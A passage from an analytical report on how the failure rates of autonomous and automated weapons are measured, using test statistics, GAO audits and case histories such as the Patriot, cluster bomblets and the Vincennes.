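| 100 | 95 | 9 | 9 percent |
| 10 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 51 percent |
| 1 | 0.95 | 10 | 91 percent |

A test range with as many targets as other objects would produce the first row, and the manufacturer could truthfully report that 99 percent of alarms were right. The last row might describe the same countryside after the enemy has withdrawn most of its vehicles. If the enemy has withdrawn all of them, every alarm is false, and the recogniser will almost certainly raise at least one false alarm per 1,000 objects.

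Engineers can set a recogniser to raise fewer false alarms, but it will then miss more targets. If it found 80 percent of targets and flagged 0.1 percent of harmless objects, 11 percent of its alarms would be false in the case with 10 targets. To bring that share below 1 percent while finding 95 percent of targets, it would have to flag no more than about 1 in 10,000 harmless objects. By the 3/n rule, testers would have to show it about 30,000 harmless objects without a single false alarm to support that rate, and the objects would have to resemble those present in the war.

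### What changes between the trial and the battle

Testers who knew the share of targets in advance could recalculate the precision. However, recall and the false-alarm rate also vary with the conditions, and the operational profile of a weapon in a future war is largely unknown and becoming broader. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the most urgent issue is the spread of modern AI into a wider range of military settings than earlier, more limited autonomous systems operated in. A Harpy has to recognise certain radar signals, while a drone that looks for vehicles with a camera has to cope with smoke, snow, rubble and local farm vehicles.

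Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, measured how much conditions matter for one recogniser. They trained a version of YOLO, a family of object detectors, on pictures of road scenes, and then counted how many of the people in other pictures from the same collection it found:

| Conditions | People in the pictures | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions together | 24,650 | 65 percent |
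| Clear weather, daytime | 4,242 | 65 percent |
| Rain, night | 375 | 58 percent |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 23 percent |

The problem in fog doesn't show in the overall figure because foggy pictures were so rare. They contained only 22 people to find, so the true share in fog could be anywhere from about 8 to 45 percent. The recogniser is very probably worse in fog, but nobody can tell from these data how much worse. The result also comes from road scenes, and a military seeker looking down from the air might be more or less sensitive to the weather. A weapon that overlooks an enemy tank fails to attack it, but a weapon that detects the tank and overlooks the people standing next to it may kill them.

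Distribution shift occurs when the situations a system meets differ from those in its training data, and in a long war the difference tends to grow. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, give the example of an army that changes its uniforms. A recogniser trained on the old uniforms becomes less accurate, even though its software hasn't changed. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how fast accuracy declines. The rate presumably varies a great deal, since ships change their appearance much more slowly than improvised drones do.

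Retraining the recogniser on new pictures could restore its accuracy, but the new version would have no performance record of its own. Engineers can save some work by running stored images through both versions and examining only those on which they disagree. If the versions disagree about 40 images out of 10,000, an analyst can check them all in an afternoon. This will catch new mistakes on the stored images but not mistakes on scenes that nobody has recorded, and such scenes are often the reason for the update.

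An enemy can deliberately trigger a mistake that was rare in a trial, making the error rate in combat far higher. Suppose a pattern of light and shadow confuses the target recogniser in 1 of every 10,000 trial engagements. If the enemy paints that pattern on objects so that it appears in 1 percent of combat engagements, and it works every time, the mistake will occur at least a hundred times as often as in the trial.

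In 2017 researchers at MIT 3D-printed a toy turtle whose colouring made a well-known image classifier take it for a rifle from almost any angle. They had full access to the classifier. An enemy would not normally have that, but might come close by capturing an intact drone. Ramos (2026), who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, argues in *We Shot the Wrong People* that deception matters most on the ground. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them, but a city street in wartime is full of wreckage, frightened civilians and fighters hiding among them. This argument rests on experience rather than measurement, but a street does contain many more objects that aren't targets, which creates more chances for false alarms.

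Human operators are supposed to catch the remaining mistakes. In the example with 10 targets, an operator who rejects nine out of ten false alarms leaves about one wrong attack per 1,000 objects, while one who rejects two out of ten leaves about eight. Operators may catch more mistakes in a trial than in battle because they have more time and know that someone is watching. A trial can also lead them to trust the machine too much. On the test range where half the objects are targets, 99 out of 100 alarms are correct, so an operator who approves every alarm will rarely be wrong. If the operator does the same on a battlefield where 1 object in 100 is a target, half the approvals will be wrong.

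At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI could select targets faster than people can verify them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). To include the operator in a risk figure, testers would need to insert known false alarms into realistic exercises and count how many the operators approve when tired and rushed.

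Recognition scores also don't measure a weapon's other functions, such as navigation. The Russian drones that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 had been trained to find fuel canisters, but *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) attributes the deaths to an error in one drone's flight path.

### Keeping a separate count for each situation

Herd and colleagues propose a remedy for the misleading average. Their method, CUBICS, divides the conditions of use into situations, such as "rain, night", and keeps a separate tally of successes and failures for each. With a neutral starting belief, the estimate for a situation is

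(successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

and its uncertainty is 2 / (trials + 2). For people in fog at dawn or dusk, the estimate is 6/24, or 25 percent, with an uncertainty of 0.08. On a clear day the uncertainty is only 0.0005. The pictures contained a single truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. A simple percentage would put its recall for such trucks at zero, but the formula gives one third, with an uncertainty of 0.67, which amounts to an admission that one truck is not enough to judge by.

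To calculate an overall figure, the method weights each situation by how often it occurs. For people, the result is still 65 percent, but with about 21 times as much uncertainty as when all the cases are pooled. The extra uncertainty, which pooling hid, comes from the thinly tested situations and from doubt about how common each situation is.

Separate counts also let an army recalculate the detection rate for the conditions it expects in its own war. If it expects to use the detector 40 percent of the time on clear days, 40 percent on rainy nights and 20 percent in fog at dawn or dusk, it should expect to find about 54 percent of people rather than 65 percent. It can also forbid use in fog until someone has tested the detector there properly, a restriction that is useful even if nobody works out the overall failure rate.

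The method depends on knowing which situation the system is in. If the software assigns an 80 percent probability to rain, CUBICS counts a failure as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 in dry weather. When Herd and colleagues deliberately labelled some clear-day results as foggy dawns, the estimate for fog became too favourable. Even a small amount of mislabelled data had a visible effect because there were so few genuine foggy-dawn cases.

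The number of situations to test also grows quickly. Five kinds of weather, three times of day, four kinds of terrain, five enemy countermeasures and six types of target make 1,800 combinations. Testing each one 300 times, enough to support a claim that the error rate is below 1 in 100 if no errors occur, would take 540,000 trials. Testers therefore have to decide which differences matter and merge situations that differ only in other ways, and two competent groups could merge them differently. CUBICS also assumes that the chance of failure is roughly constant within each situation. That may be reasonable for fog, but not for an enemy, who can learn which tactics make the weapon fail and repeat them.

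### Better trials

Militaries can gather some evidence from real battlefields without letting the weapon fire. In shadow mode, a system processes live data but controls nothing. A target recogniser could fly on reconnaissance drones for months, flagging objects while human analysts identify targets themselves, and the military could compare the results. This would expose the recogniser to real weather and clutter and a realistic share of targets. The main limitation is that an enemy has little reason to fool a recogniser that isn't yet guiding weapons.

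An army can appoint a red team, a group whose job is to defeat its own side's system. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) recommends that the Pentagon invest in red teams and better test environments, and modernise its testing instead of dismantling it. A red team's success rate depends on how clever the team is and how long it has, so it is not an estimate of the failure rate in war. Still, if a skilled team with the enemy's likely resources tries for six months and fails, that is better evidence that the system will hold up in combat than another thousand routine trials.

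Engineers can vary the weather and the enemy's tricks far more often in simulation than in live trials. But they have to check the simulator against live tests, and comparing the total number of failures isn't enough. If the real recogniser and the simulated one each miss 20 vehicles out of 200, but the real one misses vehicles under trees and the simulated one misses vehicles in shadow, the totals match only by coincidence. A few hundred live runs without a failure also can't confirm a simulator's prediction of 1 failure in 10,000 runs.

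Monitoring in service can show whether the predictions were right. This requires records of how many objects the weapon examined and rejected, as well as those it attacked. In war, it is often hard to find out what a weapon hit because the wreck may be behind enemy lines, so some mistakes will be logged as successes.

### The Pentagon's testers

A manufacturer wants to sell its weapon and a military service wants to use it, so neither is an ideal judge of the test results. In 1983 Congress created the Pentagon's independent Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, to oversee and report on trials under realistic conditions. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian posts from 126 (106 of them filled) to 30 and to end contractor support within seven days. He expected to save $300 million a year and said that the office did redundant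 work that slowed the delivery of good weapons, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published its findings on the cuts in *Weapon Systems Testing* on 30 June 2026. Officials who assess individual weapons told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, some in fields they didn't know. They thought this made it more likely that weapons with undocumented shortcomings would reach soldiers. A halt in work on a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

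Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports from the audit that staffing had recovered to 45 posts by September 2025. The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, though some of those removed had finished testing or been cancelled. Breaking Defense says the list had 173 programmes before the removals, but CBS News reported at the time of the cuts that the office was evaluating more than 230 systems, which fits Defense News' account better. As of February 2026, the list included only 15 of about 110 projects on a fast-track route that skips parts of the usual process. The officials pointed to a lack of expertise in electronic warfare, which includes jamming and false signals, two of the most likely ways for an enemy to mislead an autonomous weapon.

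GAO identified a risk, but not a confirmed case of a weapon reaching soldiers with a fault the office would have caught. In November 2025, Hegseth gave a reason for accepting that risk: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Soldiers who wait three years for a thoroughly tested weapon have to use another weapon in the meantime, which could be worse. But weighing the two dangers requires knowing how bad the new weapon is, and finding that out was part of the office's job.

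The problem predates the cuts. In another review, GAO compared the Pentagon's test policies with good practice in product development, such as involving testers early, testing repeatedly and using up-to-date digital models of the product. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reported in December that GAO found these practices largely missing from the policies for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

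### Ten projects

On 14 October 2026, GAO published a review of how the Pentagon applies its guidelines for responsible AI. For the review, GAO surveyed ten officials, each involved in building a different AI project. Some of the projects identify targets automatically, and others do work such as processing surveillance. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six officials said their teams had identified risks in using their project in an operational environment. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the guidelines, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment.

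These answers can't reliably be turned into percentages for the whole department. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* counts 378 reported uses of AI as of February 2026, so the survey covered fewer than 3 percent of them. Even if the ten cases had been a random sample, three "don't know" answers would be consistent with a true share of about 7 to 65 percent. GAO drew its cases from selected parts of the department, so even that range is unreliable. Some of the projects were also at an early stage, when an official might reasonably not know about monitoring yet.

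A team that has looked for dangers and found some could well be safer than one that reports none, so the six teams that identified risks may not be the most worrying. A survey of ten is enough to show that a problem exists, and this one found at least three projects where the responsible official knew of no plan for continuous monitoring when GAO audited them. If nobody monitors those systems, nobody will be able to calculate their failure rates later. As of February, the division that promotes the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, and GAO was told that it was unlikely to fill the rest.

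### Does the machine make fewer mistakes than people?

Supporters of autonomous weapons can accept all these doubts about testing and reply that soldiers' failure rates are unknown too. On this view, the fair question is whether the machine makes fewer mistakes than the people it would replace. Frank Kendall, Secretary of the Air Force under President Biden, argued at a public discussion on 16 July 2026 that once AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill, "let the AI do it". Air Force Times' *‘Let the AI do it’* reports that he attached two conditions. The military must be confident that the machine is better, and the machine should outperform even people at their best. He pointed out that a machine never gets tired or afraid.

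People make deadly mistakes in combat. CNA (2018), a research organisation that studies American military operations, found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces were responsible for in Afghanistan. In May 2011, soldiers in Kunar province saw four figures moving rocks near a spot the enemy had attacked from before. One seemed to have a weapon slung across the back. The soldiers attacked, killing one girl and wounding four others, aged between 6 and 17, who had been cutting grass with sickles. Friendly fire caused 19 of the 109 American casualties (17 percent) in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

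In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller complains that critics compare these weapons with an imaginary soldier who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. The soldiers whom the girls in Kunar met did not fit that description. The standard for a weapon should surely be based on what real soldiers do.

CNA's percentages are not error rates, because they don't account for how many times soldiers decided whether to shoot, including the times they correctly held their fire. The 17 percent figure for friendly fire depends heavily on how many casualties the enemy caused. If Iraqi forces had caused 900 more American casualties, the same 19 friendly-fire casualties would have made up 2 percent of the total, even though American soldiers would have been no more careful.

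A comparison is still easier to establish than an absolute rate in one important respect. If soldiers and the machine face the same scenes, and the machine makes fewer mistakes in every type of situation, then it makes fewer overall whatever mix of situations the war brings. Nobody needs to know the operational profile. Suppose, though, that the results of a trial look like this:

| Situation | Mistakes by soldiers | Mistakes by the machine |
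|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Fog | 1 in 50 | 1 in 20 |

The machine is then better overall only if less than about 23 percent of the engagements happen in fog, so the comparison again depends on the unknown profile. A sensible army would use the machine in clear weather and soldiers in fog.

A comparison also needs fewer trials when people make many mistakes. If soldiers misjudge 10 of 1,000 scenes and the machine misjudges 1 of 1,000, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Two equally good performers would produce a result at least that favourable to the machine about 0.6 percent of the time. If soldiers misjudge only 1 scene in 10,000 and the machine still makes a tenth as many mistakes, equally strong evidence would take about 100,000 scenes for each side. Kendall's claim should therefore be easiest to test in situations where soldiers make the most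 mistakes.

A trial that compares soldiers with a machine can still be misleading about how either would perform in battle. Soldiers in a trial are rested and safe. Ramos's platoon had been fighting for twenty hours in August 2009 when he authorised his men to fire on what radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated was the enemy. They hit the wrong position, and two Rangers were wounded. A trial would probably understate how often people in that state make mistakes. It would also understate how often the machine does, because no enemy has yet studied its weaknesses. Kendall's own example, a rifleman deciding whether to shoot at pop-up targets on an Army range, has no such enemy. Nobody knows whether a trial would understate the soldiers' mistakes or the machine's by more.

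Bo (2025), in a reply to Heller, disputes the framing of humans against machines, and Ramos's experience suggests one reason to do so. Ramos opposes letting a machine make the final decision, but he thinks AI that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome that day. A fair trial would therefore compare soldiers alone, the machine alone, and soldiers with the machine's help. A machine that outperforms unaided soldiers could still do worse than soldiers who use it as an adviser, provided they don't simply approve whatever it suggests.

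Even a trial that convincingly shows an autonomous weapon outperforming soldiers measures only the error rate per engagement. If the weapon makes half as many mistakes per attack as soldiers do, but is so cheap and convenient that an army uses it ten times as often, it will cause five times as many unintended engagements. CNA recommends that governments compare the rates of unintended engagements for autonomous and other weapons. To do that outside a trial, they would need records of weapons in service that count attacks as well as accidents.

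## What the service record of automated weapons shows

No armed force seems to publish records of that kind for an autonomous weapon. The nearest substitute is the history of older automated weapons, above all the Patriot, an American air-defence system whose failures in two wars led to several official investigations. A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and, usually, eight missile launchers. Its computer classifies whatever the radar detects, and the crew can either control the launches themselves or watch while the computer runs the engagement. A failure rate from this history means little unless it is clear who did the counting, what they counted, and out of how many chances.

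### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, the battery that should have protected the barracks at Dhahran did not fire at the incoming Scud. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces this to the way the computer kept time. After the radar first detects a missile, the computer predicts where the missile will be next and searches only that patch of sky, which engineers call the range gate. The computer counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count using numbers only 24 binary digits long, which lost a little precision. The error grew steadily from the moment the crew switched the system on:

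| Hours of continuous running | Clock error in seconds | Shift of the range gate in metres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After a Patriot battery had run continuously for about 20 hours, its accumulated timing error was large enough that an incoming Scud fell outside the range gate, the area where the radar looked for it, and the system could not track the missile. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. Restarting it would have taken 60 to 90 seconds and reset the error to zero.

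A failure rate per hour would describe this fault badly. Suppose two batteries each run for 1,000 hours. One crew restarts the system every 10 hours, and the fault never matters. The other crew restarts it every 100 hours, and for about 80 percent of the time its battery can't stop a Scud. The designers had expected a battery to operate for only a few hours in one place, so earlier use presumably included few runs long enough to reveal the problem.

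Israeli forces, who had attached data recorders to their Patriots, were the first to notice the shift in the gate. On 11 February the Patriot project office received their data, which showed a shift of 20 percent after eight hours. Tracking fails at a shift of 50 percent, which the gate would reach after 20 hours at the same rate. Army officials, who did not expect such long runs, never did this calculation. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

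American commanders had portable recorders too, but they left them off because they feared an unexpected shutdown. That decision also made it much harder to find out how well the Patriot had worked during the rest of the war.

### How many Scuds did the Patriot stop?

About 80 Scuds came down in or near Israel and Saudi Arabia during the Gulf War, and Patriot batteries fired at about 44 of them. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999), a review by six physicists, reports that the Army put the success rate of these engagements at 96 percent in March 1991, 69 percent in May 1991 and 59 percent in April 1992. The last figure represents 26 successes. The Army believed that the Patriot had destroyed or disabled the warhead in 22 of these, and had pushed it off course or weakened its explosion in the other four.

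*Operation Desert Storm* (Davis, 1992), GAO testimony to Congress, examined the evidence behind an intermediate claim that the Patriot had a 70 percent success rate. One of the two main sources was a spreadsheet that an Army manager had compiled from telephone calls to keep up with events. In several places it listed more warheads destroyed than missiles Iraq had launched. The other source was a single engineer's draft report on ground damage. The engineer had spent 24 days in Saudi Arabia and reached the craters days or weeks after the attacks, often after they had been filled in. The draft covered only about a third of the Saudi engagements. It also assumed that a Patriot had destroyed the warhead wherever nobody had reported damage, although some units had not looked for any.

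The Patriot's own computer did not reliably record kills either. A Patriot missile explodes close to where it calculates the target to be, and the computer then registers a "probable kill". The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* explains that the computer could register one even when the missile exploded at up to six times the maximum effective distance from the target.

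The Army had high confidence in about 11 of the successes it claimed for the Patriot, a quarter of all engagements. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments or holes in it, for about four of them. For the other seven, the evidence showed at most that a Patriot had come close. GAO concluded that the data needed to determine how many of the other Scuds the Patriot had hit did not exist.

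Lewis and Postol (1993), two researchers at MIT, tried to make up for missing evidence with television news footage. In *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War*, they argued that the footage showed many Patriots missing their Scud targets and a few hits that left the warhead intact. The footage could not show exact miss distances, because a Scud could move about 70 metres between frames and a flat picture hides depth. But the viewing angle could only make the missiles look closer together than they were, and a Patriot had to explode within 5 to 10 metres of its target to be effective, so a large apparent distance still indicated a miss. Lewis and Postol counted a clear miss only if that distance was at least three times the distance the Scud moved between frames.

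Experts GAO consulted for *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) thought the footage was too poor for any such count. The news cameras recorded 30 frames a second, while the Army's test cameras record 120 to 250. Sullivan and five colleagues later examined the objections and found most of them weak, although one of the six, O'Dean Judd, doubted whether Lewis and Postol had correctly identified the warhead among the debris. Robert Stein, an engineer at Raytheon, which makes the Patriot, disputed the review at length with two co-authors in *Response to Science & Global Security Article* (Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman, 1999).

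The disagreement is too large to be a matter of chance:

| Basis of the count | Engagements examined | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| The Army's full claim in April 1992 | 44 | 26 |
| Only the Army's high-confidence cases | 44 | 11 |
| Only the cases with strong physical evidence | 44 | 4 |
| News footage | 27 to 29 | 0 |

The footage count missed some Scuds but still includes at least 26 failures, while the Army found only 18 in all 44 engagements, so the two counts can't both be right. Sullivan and colleagues could not tell which engagements the two sides disagreed about, because the Army kept its scores for individual Scuds secret. In 1994 the American Physical Society offered to do a joint study with access to the classified data. A Pentagon official replied that the study would not add significantly to what was known.

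The Army's scorers came from the Patriot programme office and related offices, and the House committee reports that the Army paid Raytheon $520,000 to support the analysis. Sullivan and colleagues recommend that a weapon's buyers and makers never be its only judges. They also recommend assigning technical staff to combat units solely to collect data, because a crew under attack has no time to do it.

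Another count from 1991 is more relevant to unintended engagements than the disputed number of successful interceptions. The House committee found that at least 45 percent of the 158 Patriot missiles, or about 70, were fired at debris or false targets. Davis complained that the Army's assessment had left out false targets. Such launches mostly just wasted missiles in 1991, but in 2003 they could endanger the many friendly aircraft in the sky.

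### Two friendly aircraft out of how many?

Late on 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado descending toward its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Between these two accidents, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, whose pilot then destroyed the Patriot battery without causing casualties.

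Defense Science Board (2005), a summary by a Pentagon advisory committee, gives the background figures that most accident reports lack. In 30 days of war, Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With 60 Patriot units in the field, the number of occasions on which a Patriot might have observed a friendly aircraft was in the millions. The same two shootdowns therefore give very different rates:

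| What counts as a chance to go wrong | Number of chances | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A Patriot engagement | 11 | 18 percent |
| A coalition sortie | 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
| A possible observation of a friendly aircraft | Perhaps 2 million | 1 in 1 million |

*Machine Failing* also counts the F-16 incident and arrives at 3 engagements out of 12, or 25 percent. All of these figures are correct, but a pilot would want the rate per sortie, while a battery commander looking at a symbol on the screen would want the rate per engagement. The rate per engagement is high because there were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile the Patriots engaged, just as false alarms can outnumber real targets on a battlefield with few targets.

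Two accidents are also too few to estimate a rate precisely. Even when the number of sorties is known, they are consistent with anything from about 1 shootdown in 5,700 sorties to 1 in 170,000. That range assumes that the accidents were independent and that every sortie was equally dangerous, though many flights probably never came near a Patriot.

The Patriot's success rate in 2003 also depended on which Iraqi missiles were counted. The Army claimed a perfect record. In *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003), Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information called this "at best, a wild twisting of the facts", because the Army's own report listed 23 Iraqi launches and only nine interceptions. According to the Defense Science Board, only nine of the missiles threatened areas the Patriots were defending. It counted eight interceptions as certain and one as probable. Even nine successes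 out of nine can't rule out, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, a failure rate of up to 28 percent.

### Why the Patriots fired

The best public account of the Tornado's loss is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry. Several things had to go wrong together:

1. The Patriot's computer recognised radar-hunting missiles by their flight path and other features. Its criteria covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq had, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them.
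2. The Tornado carried a device that answers coded radio challenges to show that an aircraft is friendly. The device had a fault, probably a loss of power, and the cockpit gave no warning.
3. A second, simpler code might have identified the aircraft, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which may have been why.
4. Without that equipment, the crew also lacked a wider picture of the air traffic around them.
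5. The crew had about one minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and they fired in what they took to be self-defence, as their rules allowed.

If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The F/A-18's case involved a different problem. According to *Machine Failing*, when several Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft, their signals could combine into the track of a missile that did not exist.

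The Defense Science Board found broader causes behind the incidents. Patriot was designed for heavy missile attacks, in which a largely automatic system makes sense, but the 2003 war was very different. Air-defence systems shared much less information than people assumed. The coded challenge system also worked very poorly, as many training exercises had already shown, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft. The experience of 1991 may therefore have contributed to the accidents of 2003.

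Warnings had also come during flights. According to *Machine Failing*, Patriot radars locked onto friendly aircraft so often that pilots were afraid to fly near them. UPI's *UK Faults Self And US For Plane Shootdown* (2004) reports that Patriots also nearly shot down another F-18. If somebody had collected these incidents and compared them with the number of flights, the Army could have known before anyone died that it had a serious problem.

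### Bomblets in trials and in Lebanon

Unlike the Patriot, cluster munitions have failure rates from both trials and war for the same weapon. A cluster shell or rocket scatters small bomblets that should explode on impact, and those that don't can kill people years later. The bomblets don't choose targets, so their failures reveal nothing about mistaken identification. But each shell or rocket carries a fixed number of bomblets and the duds stay on the ground, so investigators can count both the failures and the total number of bomblets fired.

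The M85 was supposed to be the best bomblet of its type, with a mechanism that destroys it if the main fuse doesn't work. Manufacturers and several governments claimed that fewer than 1 percent failed. In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) examined places in southern Lebanon where Israel had used it in 2006. At the three sites with enough data for a firm figure, 9.6, 11.5 and 12.2 percent had failed. Common Dreams (2007) reported a lower estimate from Lebanon, of at least 6 percent on average, still several times the claimed rate.

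King and colleagues found reasons for the difference. The bomblet arms itself as it spins, and gunners who use a stronger charge to reach farther make it spin faster, which can break its parts. Trials usually take place on hard ground, where the impact fuse works well and the backup self-destruct mechanism gets little use. Many duds also had common-cause failures, in which damage from ejection or from collisions in the air had disabled both the main fuse and the backup.

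Some sources gave an even lower figure for the M85, a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06 percent, which excludes duds that had not armed. King and colleagues reject the distinction because rough handling can arm such a dud and then set it off. The dud rate at the worst site in Lebanon was about 200 times that figure, partly because the conditions were different and partly because the definition was.

The older American M42 and M46 bomblets suggest that war does not always multiply the trial failure rate by the same amount, which would make it harder for officials to correct for. Human Rights Watch gives their failure rate in trials as 3 to 14 percent, and Norwegian People's Aid's *NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine* estimates at least 20 percent from experience of clearing them. A rate of 20 percent would be about 1.4 to 7 times the trial rate, depending on the trial.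 The M85's failure rate was at least ten times its trial rate at most of the sites with firm figures. The M85 had better trial results but a larger error, perhaps because failures from causes that the trials excluded add proportionally more to a very low rate.

The number of bomblets also matters. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* estimates that if only 1 percent of the cluster bomblets used over southern Lebanon in 2006 had failed, about 40,000 duds would have remained. An autonomous weapon's mistakes would be harder to count than duds because the wreckage is often behind enemy lines.

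### The Vincennes and the gun at Lohatla

On 3 July 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. A person decided to fire, though the incident often appears in lists of accidents with automated weapons. The ship's combat system, Aegis, was one of the most automated of its time. It correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, while the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might.

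Automation still played a part. *Machine Failing* describes how the display showed the aircraft's altitude but not whether it was climbing or descending, so the crew had to work that out by comparing readings during a fight. According to one reconstruction, the computer also gave the airliner a new track number and assigned the old one to a Navy aircraft that was landing far away. Crew members who asked about the old number would have heard about an aircraft that really was descending. Ding blames the way the Navy developed the software. The accident counts as a failure between people and machines rather than a case of a weapon choosing the wrong target itself.

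The case from South Africa is weaker evidence still. In October 2007, a computerised anti-aircraft gun swung out of control while firing during an exercise at Lohatla and killed nine soldiers. The official investigation blamed a mechanical failure, which can also turn a gun the wrong way when no computer is aiming it. Early press reports had suggested a software fault, and the accident still appears in articles about killer robots.

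### Ukraine and Iran

Recent wars have involved far more automated attacks but have not yet produced usable failure rates. Nobody appears to have published a failure rate for AI-guided drones in Ukraine that outsiders could check. Calculating a rate from the deaths in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 would require knowing how many drones flew with the guidance switched on, how many the enemy jammed or shot down, and what the others hit.

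The term "AI-guided" also covers different kinds of weapons. Some drones search for a target themselves. Others only follow a target that a pilot has already picked, and only for the last part of the flight, so they would be semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions. A combined success rate would be misleading for both groups, because keeping a chosen tank in view is much easier for software than finding a tank among tractors.

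The American campaign against Iran in 2026 raised the same problem on a larger scale. Kane and Chaudhry write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through the Maven targeting platform, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. A deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, has become a central case in the debate about AI targeting, but the public evidence doesn't settle the dispute over what part AI played in it, if any.

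Even if software suggested the school, this would not be a failure of an autonomous weapon, because Maven is a targeting aid that makes recommendations to people. Critics reply that there can be little difference in practice. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional commission in September that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", as Oliverio reports. Testing this would require recording how many recommendations the software makes, how many of them people reject, and how many turn out to be wrong. Counting targeting aids and autonomous weapons together would hide this information. Dividing the publicly known mistakes by 13,000 strikes would give only a minimum error rate, because outsiders have not checked the other strikes and can't tell which of them began with the software.

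### What a shared record would need

Civil aviation shows what better records could look like. Governments follow common definitions of an accident and a serious incident. Airliners carry flight recorders, and airlines report their number of flights and hours flown. Since 1976, pilots in the United States have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, with some protection from penalties. As a result, investigators learn about many errors that hurt nobody, and they can compare the number of accidents with the amount of flying.

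Near misses are useful because they are more common than accidents. Suppose a Patriot shoots down a friendly aircraft once in 20,000 sorties and locks onto one by mistake 100 times as often. In a war with 41,000 sorties in 30 days, there would be about seven mistaken locks on the first day. The Army could see almost immediately that something was wrong, while it might wait two weeks for the first shootdown. But as with the nuclear near misses that Sagan studied, nobody can calculate the probability of a disaster from mistaken locks without knowing how many occur for each disaster, and that ratio will change if crews become more careful.

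Armed forces would also have to agree on what to report. UNIDIR uses "failure" for any loss of intended function and "accident" only for failures that harm people nobody meant to harm, or that harm people at an unintended time or place. By those definitions, the F-16's destruction of the Patriot battery was not an accident, since nobody was hurt. Dhahran was certainly a failure, but it was an accident only if the definition covers harm that a defensive weapon failed to prevent. Two countries with the same record would seem to have very different weapons if one reported both kinds of event and the other reported neither.

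Public databases can't replace reports from the armed forces. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 444* covers the Tornado's loss with three reports, and wrongly lists the US Air Force as the operator of the Patriot, which belonged to the US Army. That error is easy to correct, but the database also leaves out the flights on which nothing happened, a more serious limitation that Perrow found in accident reports.

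### Pooling clean records

If several countries did share their records, they could combine them. Suppose five weapon systems have each completed 2,000 engagements, with none unintended. By the 3/n rule, each record alone supports an upper bound of 3/2,000, or 0.15 percent, on the rate of unintended engagements. Their combined 10,000 engagements support a bound of 3/10,000, or 0.03 percent.

The lower bound applies to each system only if all five have the same failure rate. Otherwise, it applies only to their average. For example, four of the systems might never fail while the fifth fails in 0.15 percent of engagements. The average would then be 0.03 percent, and the chance of five clean records would be 5 percent, the same as if every system failed at the average rate. A country that owned the fifth system and relied on the pooled figure would expect 3 unintended engagements in 10,000, but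 there would be 15 on average.

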